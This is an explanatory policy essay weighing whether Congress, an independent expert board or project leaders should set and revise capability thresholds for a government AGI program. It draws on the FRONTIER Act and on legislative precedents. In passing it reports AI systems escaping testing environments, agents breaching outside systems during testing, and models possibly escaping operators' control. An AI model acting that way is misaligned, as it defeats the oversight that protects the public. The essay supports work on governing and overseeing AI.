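# Who should set and revise capability thresholds for a government AGI program

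## What a capability threshold decides in a government AGI program

A government AGI program is a state-run or state-directed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a specified action, such as pausing training or tightening security around the model. The thresholds would determine when work stops and what the builders must show before it resumes. Whoever sets or revises them would therefore hold much of the power over the project.

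The best-known official proposal for a government AGI program is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the national security implications of trade with China. All twelve commissioners approved the report, and its first of ten key recommendations was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked it to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the federal system that moves defense orders ahead of other customers' orders.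 Neither measure addresses safety or sets conditions for stopping the work. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners about the idea, described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little intention in Washington to regulate AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the strongest version of a government AGI program, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept defense contracts. With those powers, the government could claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a leading model, without having to nationalize any company. Whether this would work is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

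Public evidence shows no clear case of a government AGI program in the United States or China today, though it would be unlikely to reveal a classified one. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The Genesis Mission, which President Trump unveiled in November 2025, is described as an "AI Manhattan Project" in The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), but the announced plan was to apply AI to scientific research. The "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a task force for coordinating federal efforts, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Companies still build the leading American models. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models,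 as Lau, Frame and colleagues record in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Specialists disagree about how far the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) collects expert comments on the country's plan for 2026 to 2030. One contributor, Johanna Costigan, notes that the plan only encourages researchers to explore paths toward "general-purpose AI". Another, Charles Sun, writes that the state is not directing firms to build specific models. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that AGI is a top-priority project in the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. It cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with the backing of the city government and the science ministry. The institute's head has compared its work to "two bombs, one satellite",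 the state effort that gave China nuclear weapons and spaceflight. Yet CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the institute had chosen not to build very large language models and was working from brain science instead. Even with state backing, an institute taking that approach is much less than a national program that controls the country's best models and chips.

### Thresholds, gates and safety cases

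A threshold can refer to the computation that goes into a model, to what the model can do, or to the harm that may result.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A big advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can work out the figure before training begins. But training compute is only a rough indicator of danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

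A capability threshold names a capability that a model might have, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Evaluators can determine whether a model has that capability only once there is a model to test. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort they make to draw out the most the model can do.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability no higher than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, regulators usually require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

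A red line is a limit that applies regardless of any safeguards or arguments for lifting it. One example would be a ban on letting an AI system approve the training of its own successor. Hastings-Woodhouse wants red lines on the authority a project gives the AI systems doing its research.

A gate is a point in development that the project may not pass without approval, such as the start of a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The case that a model can safely work inside a sealed computing cluster might rest on evidence that the cluster lets out very little data and that hired attackers failed to smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If tests put a model over the threshold, the project would not be allowed past the gate until a safety case was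 accepted.

Capability thresholds have to apply early because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, catastrophe could arise during training or internal use. A spy could steal the weights, or a powerful model could escape its operators' control before anyone outside the project had heard of it. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover these cases, and a secret government project might never release anything.

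### Why thresholds measure ability instead of harm

Harm is what the public has reason to care about, so a risk threshold looks like the natural choice. Koessler and colleagues agree that it is more principled than a capability threshold. A limit on expected deaths or damage measures cyberattacks and pathogens in the same way, whereas separate capability thresholds for each can allow quite different amounts of danger. A risk threshold also accounts for likelihood. If a model could help a poisoner but no poisoner can get access to it, the danger is small.

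Risk estimates are uncertain because past incidents are few, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and rare catastrophes are hard to quantify in any field. They are also easy to manipulate, because they depend on many uncertain judgments that a developer can adjust to get a figure below the limit. Capability tests have faults too, but their results are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then building a risk model that maps the steps from an ability to a harm. The model is used to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on tests for that ability.

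One obstacle on their list, the split of knowledge between companies and governments, would shrink in a state project. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know from intelligence work who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. A government that built its own models would have both kinds of knowledge and could estimate risk better if its agencies shared what they knew, though it would still have too few past cases to draw on.

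The sequence also bears on who should decide, because it combines a value judgment with a technical one. Expertise cannot settle how much danger the public should bear. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from different industries and countries range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year. The limits vary because authorities chose different levels of acceptable risk, not because engineers measured the harm of such accidents differently. Judging which level of AI ability would bring a given amount of danger requires people who understand the models. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, and they describe an arrangement in which regulators do so and companies derive capability thresholds from that definition.

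### Five powers inside one rule

Suppose a project adopts this rule. Its testers keep a hidden set of 100 AI research tasks, each of which would take a skilled researcher about a month. If a model completes 30 percent of them, the project must report it. If a model completes 50 percent, work stops until someone shows that it is safe to continue.

Research tasks are a sensible test because an AI that can do AI research can speed up the development of its successors. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this could become too fast for people to monitor reliably. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls this threat significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively. The research tasks stay hidden so that the builders cannot train the model on the answers.

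The 30 percent figure is a reporting level, set below the threshold to provide early warning. Hastings-Woodhouse argues for a significant buffer between the capabilities that a team must report and those that halt the work. The buffer provides no warning if a model jumps from 25 to 55 percent between two tests. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore also require reports at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and after each set increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. In company policies available in 2025, that increase ranged from a factor of two at OpenAI to a factor of six at Google DeepMind.

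Even so simple a rule contains five separate powers:

1. Setting the threshold. Someone picks 50 percent, when it could have been 40 or 70.
2. Choosing the test. Someone decides which 100 tasks stand for AI research, and what counts as completing one.
3. Running the test. Someone gives the model its tools, its time and its number of attempts.
4. Ruling on the result. Someone declares that the model has or has not crossed the threshold.
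5. Changing or waiving the threshold. Someone may raise it for good, or let work continue past it this once.

A person who holds only one of these can still decide the outcome. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks, and a model completes 38 with one attempt at each and 54 with ten attempts if the best one counts. Whoever runs the test then determines whether the project stops by choosing how many attempts the model gets.

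If the model scores 47, the rule read literally lets the work continue. But the 100 tasks are a sample of the research that matters. If they are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. A cautious official would treat 47 as a crossing, while an official in a hurry could use the same arithmetic to argue that 53 is not one. Unless the rule specifies how to handle the margin of error, the person who interprets the result has as much influence as the person who chose the threshold.

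Different people or bodies can hold each of the five. Congress could write the 50 percent figure into law, an expert panel could choose the tasks, an outside laboratory could run them, an inspector could rule on the score, and only the president could grant waivers. Existing proposals already partly divide the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the team that estimates catastrophic risk from the teams that manage it, and would add specialist internal auditors. Koessler and colleagues discuss rules under which crossing a threshold triggers further tests by outside evaluators, or is referred to a company's board or a regulator with veto power. A regulator with that power can stop the work without having chosen the number or run the tests.

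The answer "Congress should set the thresholds" is therefore incomplete, because it assigns only one of the five powers. The power to waive needs the closest oversight, because its holder can undo what everyone else has done.

### When the state is builder, customer and overseer

A private company that ignores its own thresholds faces pressure from people it does not employ. Lau and colleagues' account of September 2026 includes several examples. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, companies disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, and Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. No binding federal rules followed, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, but the companies could not stop the outside pressure.

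In a government project, the same executive branch would build the model, want it for military and intelligence work, and judge whether it was safe. To counter self-serving risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator check the company's figures, but here the regulator and the builder might well answer to the same president. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads to release advanced models, and sees a danger in leaving either decision to one person. A government AGI project could put both decisions in the same chain of command.

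If the government classified the tasks, the scores and the safety case, outside scientists could not repeat the tests, and an employee who resigned in protest would risk prosecution for explaining why in any detail. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the hidden tasks lose their value if they leak, and foreign spies would learn what to steal from an announcement that a model can design a pathogen. As internal substitutes for outside scrutiny, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests legal protection for whistleblowers and a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a surrogate to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

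The state does have systems that companies lack. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. News that a model had passed 30 percent could travel as quickly. But it would stay within the executive branch, and the people receiving it may have staked a great deal on the project's success.

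There are three main candidates for setting the thresholds. Congress could fix them in statute, so that elected representatives outside the project decide how much danger the public must bear. An independent technical body, such as the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, could set and revise them, because the work requires expertise and independence from the project's schedule. Or the project's leaders could keep the decision, on the grounds that they see the evidence first and answer for the results.

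## Thresholds fixed by Congress in statute

A president can revoke a threshold set by executive order at any time. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union set its threshold of 10²⁵ operations in legislation, and it is still in force, according to a survey of such rules in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). To remove a threshold from a federal statute, a president would need a majority in the House and, under the Senate's usual rules, the votes of 60 senators to end debate.

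That durability matters because an AGI program could run for years under several presidents and project directors. A new director with a larger budget and a rival close behind would inherit a limit that Congress chose in calmer conditions, and would have to ask publicly for a change. A legal limit would also help an engineer who is ordered to continue past it. The engineer could refuse the order as unlawful and report a definite breach to an inspector general or a congressional committee, whereas with an internal guideline the engineer could only disagree with the boss.

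Congress also has the best claim to decide how much danger the public should bear, because voters can remove legislators whose choices they reject. In a secret project, the statute might be the only part of the safety rules that outsiders could read. The test tasks and results could stay classified while the public knew that work must stop at a score of 50 percent.

The best argument may be the timing. Legislators who set the threshold before training begins do not know which model will reach it, which party will hold the White House, or how much money the project will have spent by then. Once a model has completed 49 of the 100 research tasks, everybody involved knows all of this, and knows who would gain from a threshold of 60. Because legislators also know less about the technology before training, it makes sense for them to decide then how much danger to accept, but not to choose the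 100 tasks.

### A number, a description or a bar on spending

The simplest statutory limit is a number. If the number refers to training computation, auditors can check it without seeing the model, because the total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity, does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The number could instead be a test score, such as 50 of 100 tasks, but auditors would then have to repeat the test or trust whoever ran it.

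Congress could instead describe the capability in words. A law might bar the project from continuing to train any model that can, with little human direction, do AI research as well as the project's own staff. That wording would still apply if the next generation of models worked quite differently. But much of the power would go to whoever decides whether a given model fits the description.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles for regulating private AI developers. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, because nobody yet understands the risks well, and adding rules over time. It also calls for regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely. In a classified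 project there might be no third party, and courts would rarely hear claims that officials had interpreted the statute too loosely. A statute for a state project should therefore probably start with firmer rules than the paper recommends for companies.

The third form is a bar on spending. Congress might forbid the project to spend any of its funds on training a model past 10²⁷ operations until an outside board accepts a safety case. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it, and an official who knowingly and willfully spends without an appropriation commits a crime under the Antideficiency Act. Members can also attach the bar to a budget bill that the president would find very hard to veto.

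Spending bans in annual appropriations acts normally expire with the fiscal year, which makes Congress reconsider them but also means they lapse if it does nothing. Congress could avoid that lapse by funding the project only as far as the next gate, so that going further would require a new vote. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Commission recommended would weaken this control, because the executive branch could already have committed money to later stages before that vote.

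### How far Congress can bind a president on a defense project

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for them and control government spending. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them producing during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and judges still usually start from his opinion. The Court did not side with a president who had openly defied a statute in foreign affairs until 2015, in a case about the birthplace listed on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem.

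A president would find it fairly hard to challenge a limit on developing a model, since the project exists only if Congress pays for it. A limit on how commanders use a finished model in battle would be easier to challenge. The distinction would be less clear in a war, when a president might argue that a pause in training interferes with the fighting.

Congress has restricted weapons development before. In 1985, it barred the Air Force from testing an anti-satellite missile against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not conduct such tests, and the Air Force gave up the program a few years later. In 1992, it imposed a nine-month halt on nuclear tests, allowed only a few after that, and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed the law despite objecting to it. The United States then went more than three decades without an explosive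 nuclear test, even though India's 1998 tests met the condition for lifting the ban.

The closest precedent is a numerical limit on nuclear weapons research. In 1993, Congress barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. George W. Bush's administration had to ask Congress to repeal the limit, which it did in 2003. Even then, the department still needed specific authorization from Congress before it could begin engineering work on such a weapon. So a statute can restrict weapons research across two presidencies, and the restriction can be loosened in public. But the Clinton administration had little wish to build these weapons, and Congress repealed the limit within three years of the arrival of an administration that wanted to study them.

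Presidents and their staffs have also got around spending bans. After Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied with foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. In 2014, the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required before money could be spent on a transfer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department had broken both the spending ban and the Antideficiency Act, but no official faced a penalty.

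Courts may do little to enforce a statutory threshold, because individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue over a breach. Enforcement then depends on whether Congress finds out and whether enough members object. For an AGI project, a bar on spending would have to cover money and chips from every source, including a contractor's own, and test scores would have to go automatically to members cleared to see them. Otherwise the project could break the law for months before anyone in Congress knew.

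### The FRONTIER Act as a worked text

No federal statute sets capability thresholds for a government AGI program. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a detailed bill to regulate companies, and it shows how each power over a threshold can be written into legislation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues. One of those colleagues, Erin Houchin, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

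The bill's only technical threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. A "frontier model" is one that exceeds this total across its original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. Crossing the threshold would bring a developer under the law without stopping any work, and the developer's duties would grow with its size. Every frontier developer would have to report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models. "Large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The biggest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

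Congress would leave the capability thresholds to the companies. Each large developer's framework would have to explain how the developer identifies "risk thresholds" for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer would assess its models against those thresholds and review the results before deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and could perhaps use those requirements to demand stricter thresholds. But a developer that loosened a threshold would only have to publish a justification within 30 days after the change.

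The outside verifiers would check whether the biggest developers' risk controls are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a state project, that standard could justify almost anything, because officials who believe the country will lose a war without the model can put a very high value on having it. A threshold at 50 percent of the research tasks doesn't take benefits into account, so work stops when a model reaches it and people argue about the benefits afterwards.

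The Secretary of Commerce may suspend training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after finding that the danger still exists. The developer can demand a hearing and later go to court. Anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

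This limit is stated in words, and the burden of proof falls on the official who wants to stop the work. Under a capability threshold for a state project, the builders would instead have to show that continuing was safe. A secretary who was unsure whether a model was dangerous would therefore have to let a company carry on, but an official with the same doubt about a model over a capability threshold would have to keep it paused.

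#### A line that can only go up

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending figures, but may not lower it. They must aim for the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", costs, inflation and the effect on companies. A review is required at least every two years, with a published explanation of whether an increase is warranted. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation.

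Allowing the Under Secretary to raise the threshold but not lower it makes some sense for a business regulation. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will cross 10²⁶ with models that no longer worry anyone, and the Under Secretary could release them from the law. Companies also know that an official cannot suddenly extend the law to smaller models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

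For a state project, the same clause would let the executive branch loosen the limit on itself, while tightening it would require a new act of Congress. The 180-day delay is better suited to a state project because it would give Congress and the project's critics time to object before a higher limit took effect.

#### What the bill would mean for a state project

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the government trained an AGI model itself, the danger would therefore not count, however many people the model might kill. The frameworks, the outside assessments and the emergency orders all depend on that definition.

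Other definitions may also exclude a secret government laboratory. A frontier developer is "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might not describe such a laboratory. Even if it did, the laboratory would have no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it would probably never become a "large" developer with a duty to write a framework.

A project that worked through contractors would be harder to classify. A company such as OpenAI would still be a frontier developer, and its commercial models would stay under the law, but it is unclear from the text whether a training run for the Pentagon would count as federal activity. For a confidential national security deployment, a developer may delay publishing its report on the model if it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time the deployment begins. At least one official outside the Pentagon would therefore receive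 the report, though that official would still be in the executive branch.

The section on emergency orders adds a further complication, because it would be the only means by which any federal officer, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If a contractor's run did not count as federal activity and a project official ordered the contractor to halt it because the model looked dangerous, the U.S. House of Representatives text, read literally, would let the contractor challenge that order in court. Congress would need to say clearly that the rule does not apply to a project's own gates.

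The bill excludes only "lawful" work, so Congress could still regulate a government AGI program, but it would have to do so in a separate statute. If that statute set capability thresholds, work past them would be unlawful and the exclusion would not cover it.

The bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and the record showed no further action in early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. There is no sign of a vote on the FRONTIER Act since then. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

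### How a compute number goes out of date

The main objection to statutory thresholds is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. This is clearest with compute thresholds, because developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of 9 to 3,600 over the two years between reviews under the FRONTIER Act. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 10²⁵ at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²² at the fast one, so a threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would miss it in either case. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a compute threshold must come down once developers can train dangerous models beneath it.

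Lowering a threshold late may not help much, because the dangerous model may already exist. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that it may be impossible to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. An official who waited for the next two-year review could be correcting the threshold for future models while the project was already using one that should have been stopped.

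Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or giving it tools and software that let it act on its own. Ansari points out that the training thresholds now in use cover none of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, among the ways to stay below a compute threshold. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

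Compute gives regulators some useful information, and Hooker's verdict goes too far if it denies this. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that when two models get the same amount of computation to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better. They accept that any fixed threshold will become obsolete and may cover too much or too little, so they propose that the law itself provide for updating it.

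Arnold and Bernardo recommend regular reviews on a known schedule, a named official with enough expertise and staff, and the power to make quick changes between reviews. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise favors letting regulators revise compute thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can. Arnold and Bernardo would also add a purpose clause stating what the law is for and how far an update may go. For example, Congress could require updates to keep covering every model able to speed up AI research substantially. It would then be illegal for an official to raise the threshold so far that it missed such models.

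Arnold and Bernardo designed these tools partly to reassure companies, which fear surprises and regulators who keep expanding their own authority. A government project raises the opposite worry, that whoever updates the rules will serve the builders and make the rules too weak. A purpose clause still helps with that problem, but unrestricted power to update in either direction does not. Congress could let an official tighten the threshold quickly but reserve for itself the power to loosen it, which is the reverse of section 3(f).

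Another reply is to put less weight on compute. Arnold and Bernardo, like Koessler and colleagues, would use it as a first filter and add capability tests. A capability threshold does not go out of date when training takes less compute, since a model that can finish 50 month-long research tasks is equally capable whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²⁴. The tests do go out of date, because tasks leak and skills that nobody thought of in 2026 may turn out to be the dangerous ones. Congress could still set the threshold by defining the ability in the statute, and leave the choice of tasks to people who can replace them every few months.

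### Three legislated limits

Other fields have much longer experience with limits set in law. These three examples took quite different courses, for fairly clear reasons, but they are too few to show how often such limits fail.

#### The Delaney Clause

In 1958, Congress added a clause to the food safety law at the urging of New York congressman James Delaney. It barred regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause contained no numerical threshold, but in effect the threshold was zero. Two years later, Congress applied the same rule to color additives.

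The Delaney Clause's ban on cancer-causing additives became outdated because measurement improved. Chemists learned to detect substances in far smaller amounts, and laboratories tested many more chemicals on animals at high doses, so the unchanged ban came to cover substances that posed almost no danger. In 1986, the Food and Drug Administration tried to approve two cosmetic dyes by arguing that the risk was trivial. It estimated that the lifetime cancer risk from one of them was at most one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court rejected the approvals the following year because Congress had left no exception for tiny risks.

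Congress intervened when the public cared enough. When the agency moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after a study in rats, Congress blocked the ban and kept extending the block. In 1996, 38 years after the original law, Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and gave them a different standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The clause still governs additives, and in January 2025 the agency relied on it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, though it said the dye caused cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans.

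An AGI threshold could become outdated in the same way. As testers get better at elicitation, they will find more ability in the same model, so a law against "any" ability to help with a biological weapon would become stricter every year without being amended. For a state project, this is the less dangerous kind of failure, because the builders would have to go back to Congress and explain why the limit is too low. But the Delaney Clause kept some newer, safer pesticides off the market while older, riskier ones stayed on it, and an overly strict AGI limit could likewise push work toward methods that the law did not cover.

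#### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and breaking it is a crime. The law tied the limit to a visible feature, the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about 14 days and marks the point after which an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Parliament kept the limit when it revised the law in 2008.

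Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is the best evidence that a legislature can fix a technical line and make it last. The Warnock committee held a public inquiry before anyone's research depended on the answer, days are easy to count, and Parliament set up a licensing authority to inspect the laboratories. People accepted the limit even though the number was partly arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo make a similar point about speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles an hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary.

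The 14-day limit on embryo research barely restricted researchers for about 26 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments to respect the rule. Pressure to change it grew soon afterwards. In 2021, the main international society for stem cell research dropped its own blanket ban on going past 14 days, and in late 2024 the British licensing authority recommended a new limit of 28. Scientists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the 14-day limit does not cover because they are not legally embryos. An AI threshold based on the size of a model could leave a similar gap, because developers can let a small model run longer on each problem instead of training a bigger one.

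The 14-day limit held when scientists reached it in the laboratory, which matters a lot. Nobody quietly continued to day 15 and published a justification. People who want to raise the limit have argued for it in public reports, and Parliament has to make the change. But the scientists were not fighting a war or competing with a rival state, and waiting did not threaten to bankrupt anyone.

#### The debt limit

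The US debt limit has eventually gone up whenever the government reached it. Congress set an overall cap on federal borrowing of $45 billion in 1939. In July 2025, it raised the cap by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion, about 900 times the original figure. Since 1960, Congress has raised, suspended or redefined the limit about 80 times, under presidents of both parties. When the Senate refused President Eisenhower an increase in 1953, the Treasury barely managed without one until Congress approved it the next year. For long periods after 1979, the House had a rule that automatically passed an increase when it adopted a budget, so members did not have to vote on the limit itself.

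This limit was a public number in a statute, and only Congress could change it. It had every feature cited in the case for legislation, yet it restrained borrowing very little because it takes effect too late. By the time the government reaches the cap, Congress has already passed the spending and tax laws that make the borrowing necessary. Refusing to raise the cap would mean failing to pay soldiers, pensioners or bondholders, so members who dislike the debt vote for the increase or accept a deal.

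An AGI threshold could easily end up like the debt limit. If the government had bought the chips, signed the contracts and promised the armed forces a model by a certain date, a pause would waste billions of dollars and appear to help China. Congress would be under heavy pressure to raise the threshold, and each increase would make the next one easier. The comparison is not exact, because a default would do immediate and obvious damage, while a pause would mostly delay the project. In a race, though, the project's leaders would describe the delay as a disaster, and few members of Congress would know enough to contradict them.

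Congress could make a pause easier to carry out by preparing for it in advance. It could require the project to get a safety case accepted before making large purchases, such as the next computing cluster. It could write contracts that keep paying suppliers during a pause, and plan to use the idle chips for safety research or ordinary science. It could also budget for a six-month pause from the start, so that the money would already be available when a model reached 50 percent.

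## Thresholds set by an independent technical body

Congress can set a threshold years ahead, but someone still has to decide whether the latest model has reached it and whether existing tests still measure the right ability. An independent technical body, meaning a board or agency of experts outside the project's chain of command, could make those decisions. Its members would know the technology well, and none of them would lose a promotion or a contract if the project fell behind schedule. NASA tried a similar separation between engineers and program managers after the Columbia shuttle disaster.

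A board of experts can define a threshold much more exactly than Congress could in a statute. For the rule that stops work at 50 of 100 research tasks, the board could settle the test conditions and the margin of error in advance. To be 95 percent confident that a model's true success rate was below 50 percent, it would have to stop work at a score of 42. If Congress set the threshold itself, it would have to debate that calculation again whenever the test changed, and few members would want to.

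A board could also react faster. If some of the hidden tasks leaked, it could replace them within weeks. If testers found a way to get much more ability out of the same model, it could tighten the threshold at its next meeting. The Federal Reserve works roughly like this. Congress gave it the goals of maximum employment and stable prices, and a committee adjusts interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. Congress leaves those decisions to the committee partly because politicians are tempted to make credit cheap before an election, even if prices rise later. A project director with a model at 49 tasks and a deadline in March would be similarly tempted.

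Members of an independent technical body who served for several years would see many safety cases and could compare the builders' predictions with what happened. They could also read the classified evidence in full, whereas most members of Congress would depend on briefings from people who want the program to continue.

### A board with the power to stop the project

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for an independent technical board, drawn partly from interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Congress would create the board by statute and give it binding power over certain steps. Civilians would lead it, even though the project would have military uses. Its members would be technical experts who can judge a safety case for themselves, with the same access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors working on site.

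Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts on an AGI board to have votes, which would give them more power than the Manhattan Project gave its scientists. In 1945, the government set up an Interim Committee to advise on nuclear energy and the use of the bomb. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many of the project's other scientists disagreed with the four about using the bomb against Japan, but could do little except sign petitions.

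The plan bases its appointment process on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

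The AGI board would vote at four checkpoints in the life of each major model:

1. Before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The plan for the run would have to be final.
2. After pre-training, but before the later training that sharpens particular skills and adds safeguards.
3. Before internal deployment, when the project's own staff start using the model, for instance to speed up research. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
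4. Before any expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to new systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and the model would go no further unless a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the exact fraction open. On a five-member board, two-thirds and three-quarters would both require four votes, so two members voting no could hold up the project.

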